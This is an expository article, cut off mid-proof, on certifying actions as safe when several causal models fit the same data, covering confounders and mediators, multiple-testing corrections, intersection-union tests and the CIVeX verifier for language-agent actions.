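# Certifying actions as safe under several candidate causal models: error-rate corrections and robust decision rules

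## Candidate causal models, safety conditions and error rates

Certifying an action as safe means showing, before anyone takes it, that it will keep some outcome at or above an acceptable level. When the evidence comes from records of past events rather than experiments, this depends on a causal model, a set of assumptions about which quantities influence which. Several causal models often fit the same records but predict different effects for the same action. A decision-maker can then require the action to be certified under every model, act if it is certified under at least one, or weight the models by the evidence for each.

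The difficulty is partly statistical and partly causal. Checking an action against ten models requires ten tests, and the more tests an analyst runs, the more likely it is that at least one goes wrong by chance. Statisticians have standard corrections for this. But an analyst whose model has a misplaced arrow may estimate the wrong quantity, and more careful testing will not correct that error.

### Structural causal models and interventions

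A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, together with a probability distribution for the noise. In *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) write each equation as X_i := f_i(parents of X_i, N_i), where the parents of X_i are the variables that influence it directly and the noise terms N_i are independent of one another. Changing a parent changes X_i, but not the reverse. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. No path along the arrows may return to its starting point, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

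An intervention, written do(T = t), sets a variable T to the value t from outside. It replaces T's equation with the constant t and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into T and changes nothing else. *Causality, mediation and time* recounts that Judea Pearl, who introduced the notation, calls this operation surgery. Setting T to t is different from observing that T equals t. Patients who happen to take a high dose of a drug may differ from other patients in many ways, whereas patients whom a trial randomly assigns to the high dose differ, on average, only in the dose.

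The total effect of T on Y is the change in the average of Y, through all causal paths, when an intervention raises T by one unit. In a linear model, each directed path from T to Y contributes the product of its coefficients, and the total effect is the sum of these products.

All this assumes a graph, and Padh and colleagues doubt that analysts can usually settle on one. Experts hesitate to rule out a dependence, or they disagree about particular arrows. Algorithms that learn graphs from data often return a set of graphs, and those that return a single one rely on untestable assumptions or tuning choices. In Padh and colleagues' four-variable example, the analyst is sure of three arrows and has ruled out two, but five graphs remain. Below, a candidate model is one of K structural causal models that the decision-maker treats as possibly true.

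### Confounders and mediators

Suppose T is the dose of a drug, Y is a score for the patient's health and Z is a measure of kidney function. Z is a confounder if it influences both T and Y, for example if doctors give higher doses to patients with good kidneys, who do better anyway. Z is a mediator if T influences Z and Z influences Y, for example if the drug improves kidney function, which then improves health.

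An analyst who wants the total effect has to adjust for a confounder. That means comparing patients who share the same value of Z and then averaging the comparisons over the distribution of Z in the whole population:

p(y | do(T = t)) = ∫ p(y | t, z) p(z) dz

Without the adjustment, a comparison of high and low doses mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of having had good kidneys to begin with. If Z is a mediator, the same adjustment removes the part of the drug's effect that passes through Z and leaves only the direct effect. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the path from T through Z to Y is one of the ways T influences Y, so it belongs in the total effect. When T has no parents and no hidden common cause with Y, comparing p(y | t) across doses gives the total effect without any adjustment.

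For jointly normal variables, Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, estimate the effect of T on Y as the coefficient of T in a regression of Y on T and the parents of T. This method covers both cases because the regression includes a confounder, which is a parent of T, and leaves out a mediator, which is a child of T.

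Researchers get this wrong, often by adjusting for every variable they measured. *Not always towards the null* cites a review of observational studies of multiple risk factors in which roughly seven in ten studies adjusted each factor for all the others, regardless of the role each one played. This can do harm because the data do not always reveal which variables are mediators, as the next example is meant to show.

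### The running example

Let Y be a safety outcome that follows

Y = −T + 3Z + noise,

and let the regression of Z on T have slope 1. The proposed action is to raise T by one unit. Everyone agrees that T and Z come before Y and that no hidden variable interferes. The only dispute is about the arrow between T and Z.

If Z is a confounder, raising T by one unit leaves Z unchanged and changes Y by −1, which is the coefficient of T in a regression of Y on T and Z. If Z is a mediator, raising T by one unit also raises Z by one unit, which adds 3 to Y. The net change is then −1 + 3 = +2, which is the coefficient of T in a regression of Y on T alone. These values all hold, for example, when T has a variance of 1, Z has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.

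| | Confounder model | Mediator model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | Z → T, Z → Y, T → Y | T → Z, Z → Y, T → Y |
| Equation for T | T = 0.5Z + noise of variance 0.5 | T = noise of variance 1 |
| Equation for Z | Z = noise of variance 2 | Z = T + noise of variance 1 |
| Equation for Y | Y = −T + 3Z + noise | Y = −T + 3Z + noise |
| Regression that gives the effect | Y on T and Z | Y on T |
| Effect of raising T by one unit | −1 | +2 |

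In *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, Zhao (2026) analyses a more general form of this contrast. There the effect is β if Z is a confounder and β + ab if Z is a mediator, where a is the slope from treatment to mediator and b is the slope from mediator to outcome. The running example has β = −1, a = 1 and b = 3.

### Why the records cannot settle the dispute

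The models in the table's two columns generate the same joint distribution of T, Z and Y. Any joint density of T and Z factors in two ways, as p(z)p(t | z) or as p(t)p(z | t), and the two models differ only in which factorisation they treat as causal. Both models share the last factor, p(y | t, z). They therefore fit the data equally well, however many records are available.

Models of this kind are observationally equivalent, meaning that they fit every distribution of passively collected data equally well, so only experiments or outside knowledge can separate them. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a test that needs no calculation. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same uncoupled head-to-head nodes. An uncoupled head-to-head node is a variable that receives arrows from two others that are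 not linked to each other. In the running example the graphs are complete, meaning that every pair of variables is linked, so none of them can contain such a node. All six complete graphs on three variables are therefore equivalent. Knowing that Y comes last eliminates four of them and leaves the two in the table.

Independence tests can sometimes identify a sparser graph. With three variables and two links, they can identify the graph in which both arrows point to the middle variable, because the outer variables are then independent until one conditions on the middle one. The other possible graphs, two chains and a fork, imply the same independences, so no set of independence tests can tell them apart, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) gives an example with three equivalent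 graphs in which the effect of one variable on another is either zero or bc, a product of two path coefficients, so the data do not determine whether there is any effect at all.

*Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) illustrates the same problem for teaching, using four simulated data sets of 100 points each. Each data set comes from a different mechanism, and in two of them the third variable is a confounder or a mediator. In all four, the regression of outcome on exposure has slope 1, and the correlation between the exposure and the third variable is 0.7. Adjusting for the third variable correctly gives an effect of 0.50 in the confounder data, but it gives 0.00 in the mediator data, where the true total effect is 1. These data sets match only in some summaries, and their adjusted slopes differ. The running example is more difficult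 because its two models agree on the entire distribution.

The equivalence depends on the models' weak assumptions. *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021) lists cases in which data can identify the graph, including linear equations with non-normal noise and nonlinear equations with additive noise. For normal models, *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) notes that assuming equal noise variances can distinguish equivalent graphs. That assumption would rule out the confounder model here, because T would have to vary at least as much as Z, and the records show a variance of 1 for T and 2 for Z. Assuming only that the noise variances differ by less than a factor of four might also be enough. By Zhao's formula, a confounder model can match a mediator model with slope 1 only if the noise variances are allowed to differ by at least that factor, and those of T and Z in the table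 range from 0.5 to 2, exactly a factor of four. The running example assumes normal noise and places no limits on its variances.

A further variable, such as W in Zhao's model, could also help. W influences T directly and has no direct link to Z or Y. W and Z are correlated if Z is a mediator, because W changes T and T changes Z, but uncorrelated if Z is a confounder. As the link from W to T weakens, however, this correlation becomes harder to distinguish from noise, while the two effects still differ by ab (3 in the running example). The dependable remedy is to set T at random and observe Z, which responds to T only if it is a mediator. Someone who must first certify that changing T is safe may not be able to do this.

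### The safety condition and the lower confidence bound

The true effect θ is the change in Y that the action would cause. The safety condition is θ ≥ τ, where the threshold τ is the lowest effect that the decision-maker will accept. In the running example τ = 0, so the action must not lower Y. The action meets this condition if Z is a mediator but not if Z is a confounder.

The model-specific effect ψ_k is the effect of the action computed from the data's distribution assuming candidate model k is true. If model k is true, ψ_k = θ. If it is false, ψ_k may still equal θ but need not. ψ_k is defined either way because it is only a feature of the data's distribution, such as a regression coefficient. Zhao defines the target of each candidate graph the same way, so it has a value even for distributions the graph could not have produced. In the running example, ψ_C = −1 for the confounder model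 and ψ_M = +2 for the mediator model.

With finite data, the analyst has only an estimate of ψ_k. A lower confidence bound L_k is a number computed from the data that exceeds ψ_k with probability at most α, usually 5%. For a roughly normal estimate it is

L_k = estimate of ψ_k − 1.645 × standard error.

The running example uses a standard error of 0.4 for both estimates. About 113 records would give this standard error in both regressions, assuming the variances in the table and a noise variance of 9 in the equation for Y. Each bound is therefore 0.66 below its estimate. If the estimates are −1 and 2, then L_C = −1.66 and L_M = 1.34.

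Certifying an action under model k means declaring it safe because L_k ≥ τ. If ψ_k is actually below τ, L_k can reach τ only by exceeding ψ_k, which happens with probability at most α. In the running example, the action is certified under the mediator model, because 1.34 is above zero, but not under the confounder model.

That argument does not use θ. It limits how often the analyst certifies when ψ_k is below the threshold, but ψ_k may be the wrong quantity. The analyst cannot detect this from the regression statistics either. As Zhao points out, with jointly normal data the regression of Y on any fixed set of variables has its usual exact distribution whether or not the candidate graph is correct. If the confounder model is true and θ = −1, L_M is still a valid 95% lower bound on ψ_M = 2, but it is useless as a lower bound on θ because its typical value is 1.34. Collecting four times as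 much data would halve the standard error to 0.2 and raise the typical bound to 1.67, even further above θ.

An analyst can make two kinds of error. Sampling error is the gap between the estimate and ψ_k. It shrinks as data accumulate, and a stricter α guards against it. Model error is the gap between ψ_k and θ, and neither more data nor a stricter α reduces it. If the confounder model is true, the mediator model's error is 3 units.

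### Family-wise error and the Bonferroni correction

Certifying an action as safe under model k amounts to rejecting the null hypothesis that ψ_k < τ. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, or false positive, and a test at level α limits its probability to at most α. Such tests correspond exactly to confidence bounds. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes a confidence interval as the set of parameter values that a test does not reject, and L_k is the lower end of a one-sided interval of that kind.

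The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If m null hypotheses are all true, the tests are independent, and each has exactly a 5% chance of a false positive, this rate is 1 − 0.95^m, which rises with the number of tests. It is about 40% for ten tests and above 99% for a hundred.

The Bonferroni correction brings that rate back down to at most α by running each of K tests at level α/K. For ten tests and an overall rate of 5%, each test runs at 0.5%. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the overall rate is at most K × α/K = α. This holds however the tests depend on one another, which matters when the same data set is used for every model. In the running example, with the variances given above, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, so Bonferroni applies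 but the formula for independent tests does not.

The same method works for confidence bounds. If each L_k has error probability α/K, then with probability at least 1 − α, every L_k is at or below its own ψ_k. This lowers the bounds. In the running example, with two models and an overall error rate of 5%, each bound is 0.78 below its estimate, compared with 0.66 without the correction. With ten models, it would be 1.03 below, and some actions that would have passed without the correction would no longer pass. Hemerik adds that the method is stricter than necessary when many of the null hypotheses are false or when the tests have strong positive dependence.

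A false positive in this sense is a mistake about some ψ_k. The harmful error is a false certification, which means taking an action whose true effect θ is below τ. A false certification can occur without any false positive. If the confounder model is true and the mediator model certifies the action, the mediator test has made no error, since ψ_M really is above zero, but taking the action still lowers Y.

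The intersection rule allows an action only if every candidate model certifies it. The union rule allows an action if at least one candidate model certifies it. In the running example, with estimates of −1 and 2, the union rule allows the action and the intersection rule does not. Both rules use K tests, but a decision based on several tests does not always need a Bonferroni correction. Hemerik's example is equivalence testing, in which a researcher declares two means close only if one test rules out a large positive difference and another rules out a large negative one. Each test can run at the full α because at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true. Which of the two rules needs a correction when the tests belong to rival causal models, and what does the correction achieve?

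## Requiring every candidate model to certify the action

The intersection rule needs no Bonferroni correction. Each model's test can run at the full level α, and the probability of a false certification is still at most α however many candidate models there are, as long as the true model is one of them.

To prove this, let k* be the true model and suppose the action is unsafe, so that θ < τ.

1. Under the intersection rule, the decision-maker acts only if L_k ≥ τ for every candidate model k.
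2. One of these models is k*, so acting requires L_k* ≥ τ.
3. The action is unsafe, so τ > θ, and therefore L_k* > θ.
4. Model k* is true, so θ = ψ_k*, and therefore L_k* > ψ_k*.
5. L_k* is a lower confidence bound for ψ_k*, so this happens with probability at most α.

The argument holds for any number of models and any dependence between their tests, even if the other models use the same data as k* or estimate something meaningless. Those models can block the action, but they cannot certify it without k*, and the analyst does not need to know which model is k*. An analyst who is unsure whether a model belongs on the list can therefore add it without raising the probability of a false certification.

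In the running example, suppose that Z is a confounder, so that θ = −1. The confounder model certifies the action only if its estimate is at least 0.66, which is 1.66, or about 4.1 standard errors, above the true value. This happens with probability about 0.00002. The mediator model certifies the action more than 99.9% of the time, but the intersection rule also requires the confounder model to certify it.

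The false certification rate is so low here because the true effect is far below the threshold. If the coefficient of T were just below 0 instead of −1, the confounder model would certify the action almost 5% of the time and the mediator model would still nearly always certify it. The rule's false certification rate would then be close to its 5% limit but not above it.

A correction would only make the decision-maker refuse more often. Suppose the two estimates were 0.7 and 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.4. The uncorrected lower bounds are 0.04 and 0.24, so both models certify the action. With the Bonferroni correction, the first bound falls to −0.08 and the decision-maker refuses, although the uncorrected rule already had the required guarantee.

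The rule also refuses the action when Z is a mediator and the action is safe, but so would any other rule with the same guarantee. The two models are observationally equivalent, so a rule that uses only the records certifies the action equally often under both. If it does so at most 5% of the time when Z is a confounder, the same limit applies when Z is a mediator. To certify the action more often, a decision-maker needs an experiment, outside knowledge or a weaker guarantee.

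### Intersection-union and union-intersection tests

Statisticians developed this argument for product inspection. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, technical report 1980, journal article 1982) considers a buyer who accepts a product only if it meets several standards. Its example is upholstery fabric, for which an industry specification sets nine standards, including a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds and a surface that withstands 15,000 cycles of abrasion. The buyer tests each standard at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

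The null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard. If it fails standard i, the buyer accepts it only if test i wrongly passes it, which happens with probability at most α. Berger's proof does not require a joint model of the nine measurements. A realistic one would be very hard to build, because some measurements are continuous, others are counts of passes, and some are probably correlated. The proof also holds when the fabric fails several standards at once, so it covers more than the equivalence test in Hemerik's example, where at most one null hypothesis can be true.

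Berger also shows that, under mild conditions, the method's error rate reaches exactly α in the worst case, when the fabric just fails one standard and easily passes all the others, so the method is not needlessly strict. He then restates a 1952 theorem by Erich Lehmann that compares the method with other non-random level-α tests that never switch from accepting a product to refusing it when every measurement improves. Under further conditions, the method accepts good products at least as often as any of these tests.

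The buyer cares about all nine standards, whereas a decision-maker with several causal models cares only about the true effect. The intersection rule tests the null hypothesis that at least one ψ_k is below τ, which can be true even when the action is safe. If Z is a mediator in the running example, ψ_C is −1 but θ is +2. If the models are observationally equivalent, however, the data cannot show which one is true, so a rule that limits false certifications to α must keep to that limit whenever any ψ_k is below τ. Lehmann's theorem then supports the intersection rule if the theorem's conditions hold, as they do when the estimates are jointly normal with known standard errors and each ψ_k can take any value. If the models are not equivalent, the data may be evidence against some of them, and a less strict rule may have the same guarantee.

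In *Familial inference*, Thompson, Forbes and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to a different ambiguity. A scientist may claim that mammals typically sleep as long as they are awake without saying whether "typically" refers to the mean or the median. In data on 83 species, testing whether the ratio of sleeping to waking hours equals 1 gives a p-value of 0.698 for the mean and 0.028 for the median. (A p-value is the lowest level α at which a test rejects its null hypothesis.) Thompson and colleagues reject the claim only if the data rule it out for every measure of centre in a family that runs from the median to the mean. They use Bayesian probabilities instead of error rates, and do not reject the claim because they find a probability of 0.633 that at least one of these measures equals 1.

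Berger's method is usually called the intersection-union test. It is easily confused with the union-intersection test, which goes back to Roy (1953), *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction*. Roy called his method "Type I", but later authors, including Olkin and Tomsky (1981), *A New Class of Multivariate Tests Based on the Union-Intersection Principle*, use the current name. The null hypothesis of a union-intersection test is that all the component hypotheses are true, so rejecting any one of them is enough to reject it. Purdue University's *Hypothesis Testing* gives the ordinary two-sided t test as an example. The hypothesis that a mean equals a given value combines two claims, that the mean is no higher and that it is no lower, and the test rejects if the data contradict either. Each of the two one-sided tests has to run at α/2.

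| | Intersection-union test | Union-intersection test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | At least one component hypothesis is true | Every component hypothesis is true |
| Rejects when | Every component test rejects | At least one component test rejects |
| Level that suffices for each of K tests | α | α/K |
| Null hypothesis for K causal models | At least one ψ_k is below τ | Every ψ_k is below τ |

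In each name, the first word describes how the rejection regions combine and the second describes how the null hypotheses combine. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrects blog commenters who had credited him with the union-intersection method. He points out that the method's overall error rate is higher than α if each component test runs at level α.

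A single decision can involve both tests. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe how Spotify decides whether to release a product change after a randomised experiment. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, has to improve, so the tests on these metrics need a correction to α. The change must also not reduce any guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, by more than a set margin. The guardrail tests need no correction to α because the change has to pass all of them.

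### Why the matching confidence interval is a union

The names become more confusing when an analyst reports confidence intervals instead of tests, because the intersection rule for tests corresponds to the union of the models' confidence intervals. Under this rule, the combined test rejects a value only if every model's test rejects it. A confidence interval contains the values that a test does not reject, so a value stays in the combined set if at least one model's interval contains it.

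In the running example, with estimates of −1 and 2, the confounder model's one-sided interval runs from −1.66 upwards and the mediator model's from 1.34 upwards. Their union starts at −1.66 and includes effects below zero, so the decision-maker refuses the action. Their intersection starts at 1.34, which would permit the action, but it excludes the true effect of −1 if Z is a confounder. An analyst who takes "intersection rule" to mean intersecting the intervals would therefore apply the union rule by mistake.

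The union of the intervals contains θ whenever the true model's interval does, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. The lowest of the bounds L_1, …, L_K is therefore a valid lower confidence bound for the true effect. This bound is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because decision-makers with different thresholds can all use it, and they can choose their thresholds after seeing it.

The intervals need the same error rate as the tests. In *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, Berger and Hsu (1996) discuss trials of whether two versions of a drug act alike. They say the common misconception that tests at level α generally correspond to confidence sets at level 1 − 2α has led to incorrect statistical practice, and they describe how to construct sets at level 1 − α instead.

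### CIVeX

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) applies the intersection rule to language agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. An agent may delete data, restart a service or change a database. Existing safeguards check whether the agent has written the command correctly and has permission to run it. The CIVeX verifier also checks whether the action will have the intended effect.

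CIVeX approves an action by issuing a certificate that records the causal graph, the assumptions, the argument that identifies the effect, the estimate and its one-sided lower confidence bound. The certificate also contains a digital fingerprint of the data and an upper limit on the potential harm. An effect is identified under a graph if the graph and the distribution of the data are enough to determine it. CIVeX tries to identify the effect by backdoor adjustment, which adjusts for confounders, or by front-door adjustment, which uses a mediator when a confounder is hidden.

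Tool calls that only observe or compute something run without a certificate, and CIVeX rejects malformed or forbidden calls at once. For the rest, it takes a set of candidate graphs and returns one of four verdicts:

- EXECUTE, if every graph identifies the effect, the lowest of their lower bounds reaches the threshold and the action's cost is within a set limit.
- REJECT, if every graph identifies the effect but the lowest bound is below the threshold or the cost is too high.
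- EXPERIMENT, if at least one graph does not identify the effect and the action is reversible and within the cost limit.
- ABSTAIN, if at least one graph does not identify the effect and the action is irreversible or too costly.

In Rovai's worked example, an agent proposes to add an index to a database table to reduce delays. The numbers of queries and writes both influence whether the table has an index and how long the delays are, so CIVeX adjusts for them. It estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The bound is above the threshold of zero and the cost of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.5, so the verdict is EXECUTE. If the graph also contained a hidden common cause of the index and the delays, the effect would not be identified and the verdict would be EXPERIMENT or ABSTAIN.

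The intersection rule takes the lowest bound across the graphs. The treatment of mixed sets, in which only some graphs identify the effect, protects the same guarantee. A more permissive verifier that took the lowest bound among only the graphs that identify the effect might leave out the true graph, and the proof would then fail at step 2.

CIVeX returns EXPERIMENT when a graph does not identify the effect, but not when two graphs identify different effects. In the running example, both graphs identify the effect and the lowest bound is −1.66, so CIVeX would return REJECT, even though setting T at random might show that the action is safe.

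Rovai states that the rule needs no correction for the number of graphs if they include the true one, and reserves the Bonferroni correction for a variant that executes if any graph's bound passes. His reason is that execution requires all the safety conditions to hold. That is correct, but the argument also depends on one of those conditions belonging to the true graph. His appendix has a different proof, which runs each graph's test at α/K and adds up the error probabilities. This is also valid but stricter than the main text requires.

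The guarantee limits the probability that a proposed action is both harmful and executed by CIVeX, not the share of executed actions that are harmful. Rovai's abstract nonetheless describes the bound as a rate "per execute". If nearly all proposed actions are harmful, most of the few that CIVeX executes could be harmful too.

CIVeX executed no harmful actions on the main benchmark in Rovai's evaluation, but the verifier was given only one graph at a time. The evaluation therefore did not test taking the lowest bound across graphs or the treatment of mixed sets, so the multi-graph rule's support comes from the proof.

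### Evidence factors

Researchers use a similar rule in evidence factors analysis of observational data. They test one causal hypothesis several times on the same data set, each time under a different causal model, and combine the p-values. If they assume only that at least one of the models is correct, they can use the largest p-value as the combined p-value. They then reject the hypothesis only if every test rejects it.

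Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling (2026) note in *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* that evidence factors usually also require two conditions. The analyses must not share sources of bias, and if the hypothesis is true, their p-values must not tend to be jointly smaller than independent random numbers between 0 and 1. These conditions are often hard to justify. The largest p-value is valid without them, by the proof above, but they matter for methods that combine p-values in other ways, such as counting several moderately small ones as strong joint evidence.

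If researchers assume that at least two of three models are correct, they can require only two certifications, because any two of the models include at least one correct one. Either correct model could wrongly certify an unsafe action, so each test has to run at α/2 to keep the overall error rate at most α. If only one of the three models is correct, requiring two certifications no longer guarantees that error rate.

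### Yang and colleagues' product test

Yang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests*, construct another test that is valid in large samples if at least one of K causal models is correct. It does not require the models to have separate sources of bias. The null hypothesis is that the action has no average effect, or θ = 0. If this is true and at least one model is correct, then at least one ψ_k is zero, and so is the product of all of them. The test statistic is the estimated product divided by its standard error:

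T = (ψ̂_1 × ψ̂_2 × … × ψ̂_K) / √(Σ_j Σ_k g_j g_k c_jk)

Here ψ̂_k is the estimate of ψ_k, g_k is the product of all the estimates except ψ̂_k, and c_jk is the estimated covariance of ψ̂_j and ψ̂_k. If exactly one ψ_k is zero, T is approximately standard normal in large samples, so the test rejects at the 5% level when |T| > 1.96.

The test rejects less than 5% of the time if two or more of the ψ_k are zero, which can happen when the null hypothesis is true and two models are correct. The test can also miss a real effect if a wrong model has ψ_k = 0. Yang and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 to 1,000 records. The false positive rate approached 5% when one model was correct and the others had non-zero ψ_k, and it was close to zero when more than one model was correct.

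They applied the test to 3,477 people in the Framingham Heart Study, an American study of heart disease, to find out whether smoking changes blood glucose. They considered three models:

- The backdoor model assumes that smoking and glucose have no common causes beyond the measured ones, which are age, sex, body mass index, past heart disease and past glucose.
- The front-door model allows hidden common causes but assumes that smoking affects glucose only through high blood pressure.
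- The instrumental-variable model assumes that past high blood pressure influences smoking, affects glucose only through smoking and shares no hidden cause with glucose.

| Model | Estimated effect of smoking on glucose | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.32 | −1.2 to 1.8 | 0.67 |
| Front-door | −0.038 | −0.090 to 0.014 | 0.15 |
| Instrumental variable | −47.7 | −62.8 to −32.6 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

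An analyst who trusted only the instrumental-variable model would conclude that smoking greatly reduces glucose. The effect is not significant under the joint test (p = 0.68) or under the intersection rule, which uses the largest of the three p-values (0.67). Yang and colleagues give reasons to doubt each model. For example, health-conscious people may smoke less and also eat better, and smoking may affect glucose through appetite or exercise.

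The product test is often stricter than the intersection rule. Suppose there are two independent estimates with standard errors s_1 and s_2, and let z_k = ψ̂_k / s_k. The formula becomes

T = ψ̂_1 ψ̂_2 / √(ψ̂_2² s_1² + ψ̂_1² s_2²),

and dividing the top and bottom by ψ̂_1 ψ̂_2 gives, apart from its sign,

T = 1 / √(1/z_1² + 1/z_2²).

If both z-values are 2.5, each test rejects on its own, with a p-value of about 0.012. But T is 2.5/√2 = 1.77, which is below 1.96, so the product test does not reject. For independent estimates, T is always closer to zero than the smallest z-value, so the product test can reject only if every separate test does. With three independent estimates of equal strength, each would need a z-value of about 3.4 for the product test to reject. The intersection rule requires only 1.96 from each and has the same guarantee.

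The two tests disagree on real data in Yang and colleagues' second application, which studied whether attending a Catholic high school affected the later income of 4,450 men in Wisconsin. Two instrumental-variable models and a backdoor model gave p-values of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, 0.0094 and 0.0004, so the intersection rule rejects at the 1% level. The product test gives 0.095 and does not reject even at the 5% level. Yang and colleagues attribute this to positive correlations between the estimates, but that is only part of the explanation. With uncorrelated estimates, the formula would still give a p-value of about 0.04, more than four times the largest of the three.

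A bigger problem for certifying safety is that the test detects any effect, whether benefit or harm. In the running example, with estimates of −1 and 2, standard errors of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, T is about −2.9 and the p-value is about 0.004. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis of no effect, since the true effect is either −1 or +2, but the decision-maker still does not know whether the action is safe. The sign of T does not settle this either, because the product of the two estimates is positive both when they both indicate benefit and when they both indicate harm.

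The Framingham results show the reverse case, in which the test does not reject but the data still support a safety claim. Suppose the requirement is that smoking raises average glucose by no more than 2 units. The upper ends of the three intervals are 1.8, 0.014 and −32.6, so all three models certify this. If at least one of the models is correct, the probability of wrongly certifying it is at most about 2.5%.

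## Acting when any one candidate model certifies the action

With a Bonferroni correction, the union rule limits the false certification rate to α if all the candidate models identify the same true effect. This limit doesn't hold when the models predict different effects, and the rule can then lead to a harmful action almost every time.

### Several models with one effect

Two candidate models can have different arrows but imply the same effect of the action. Suppose doctors set the dose T by looking at blood pressure B, and kidney function Z affects health Y. One graph has an arrow from Z to B and another from B to Z. Under both graphs, the confounding between T and Y runs through B and then Z, so an analyst can remove it by adjusting for either variable. The two regressions give slightly different estimates in a finite sample, but they estimate the same effect.

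In *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026) use the term "identification multiplicity" for cases where several distinct formulas give the same causal quantity. There can be many such formulas; two example graphs in *A Robustness Test for Estimating Total Effects with Covariate Adjustment* (2022) have 72 and 96 valid adjustment sets for a single effect.

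In such cases ψ_1 = … = ψ_K = θ. If the analyst tests each model at level α/K, the probability of a false certification is at most α:

1. Suppose the action is unsafe, so that θ < τ.
2. Under the union rule, the decision-maker acts only if L_k ≥ τ for at least one model k.
3. For that model, L_k ≥ τ > θ = ψ_k, so the bound exceeds the effect it is meant to bound.
4. For each model this has probability at most α/K, so the probability that it happens for at least one of the K models is at most K × α/K = α.

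The argument requires only that every ψ_k is below τ whenever θ is, so the effects need not be equal. For example, a wrong model that always understates the effect meets this condition.

The correction is necessary because each extra model adds another chance to certify an unsafe action. Suppose the true effect is just below the threshold and two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, as in the running example. If each model is tested at the 5% level, at least one certifies the action in about 8.8% of samples. The correction lowers this to about 4.5%.

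An analyst who tries several adjustment sets and reports only the most favourable one is in effect applying the union rule. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers need a correction for a claim about a set of hypotheses, but not for separate claims about individual ones. By that argument, an analyst who commits to one adjustment set in advance can test it at the full α, however many others they look at afterwards. The correction becomes necessary when the analyst chooses the adjustment set after seeing the results.

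### Improving on Bonferroni

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/K, the next smallest with α/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The two estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 from the previous section, with standard errors of 0.4, have one-sided p-values of 0.040 and 0.012. Bonferroni compares both with 0.025, so only the second model certifies the action. Holm compares 0.012 with 0.025 and then 0.040 with 0.05, so both models certify it.

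Hemerik proves that this is still valid. If N of the K null hypotheses are true, then with probability at least 1 − α, all their p-values exceed α/N. In that case, Holm's method never rejects a true hypothesis, because at least N hypotheses remain before any true one is rejected, which keeps the threshold at or below α/N.

Holm's method starts with the same step as Bonferroni's and stops if no model passes at α/K. Using Holm instead of Bonferroni therefore never changes whether the union rule acts, and can only add certificates. The extra certificates are useful when the models are rivals and the analyst wants to know which of them support the action. When the models share one effect, a single certificate already applies to all of them.

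A real improvement on Bonferroni has to use the joint distribution of the estimates. Estimates from the same records are often strongly correlated, and Bonferroni doesn't account for this. With ten estimates and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, Bonferroni requires at least one estimate to be 2.58 standard errors above the threshold, which keeps the error rate to about 1.5%. Lowering the requirement to about 2.08 standard errors would raise the error rate to the allowed 5%.

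Analysts can find such a cut-off by resampling. Vesely and Andreella (2026) do this in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* for many versions of a regression fitted to clustered data, such as repeated measurements on the same people. They randomly flip the signs of the clusters' contributions to the test statistics, while preserving the dependence between the versions, and compare the observed statistics with the flipped ones.

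Pipper, Nordland and Holst (2025), in *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses*, go further and let moderately strong estimates support each other. Let z_1 be the larger and z_2 the smaller of two estimates, both measured in standard errors above the threshold, and let ρ be their correlation. If z_1 is positive and z_2 is greater than ρz_1, their statistic is

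(z_1² + z_2² − 2ρz_1z_2) / (1 − ρ²).

If z_2 is lower than that, it adds nothing and the statistic is z_1². Suppose both estimates are 1.8 standard errors above the threshold and ρ = 0.5. Neither reaches the 1.96 that Bonferroni requires. The joint statistic is 4.32, which gives a p-value of about 0.038, so the joint test rejects the hypothesis that both effects are below the threshold. Pipper and colleagues show that, at very strict error levels, a test based on the smallest p-value can need up to 2/(1 + ρ) times as many records for the same power, which is a third more when ρ = 0.5.

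If the models do share one effect, the union rule is still valid, but a simpler method is a better choice. García Meixide and Ríos Insua note that any fixed weighted average of the estimates then has the same target, so the analyst can average them and run one test at the full α. In the running example's setting, the average of two estimates has a standard error of about 0.35 and must reach 0.57 to pass, whereas the corrected union rule requires one estimate to reach 0.78. If the true effect is 1, the average passes in about 89% of samples and the union rule in about 85%.

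### When only one of the models is true

For rival models, step 3 of the proof fails, because θ = ψ_k only for the true model. A weaker result survives:

1. Suppose the action is unsafe under every candidate model, so that ψ_k < τ for all k.
2. The decision-maker acts only if L_k ≥ τ for at least one model, and then L_k > ψ_k.
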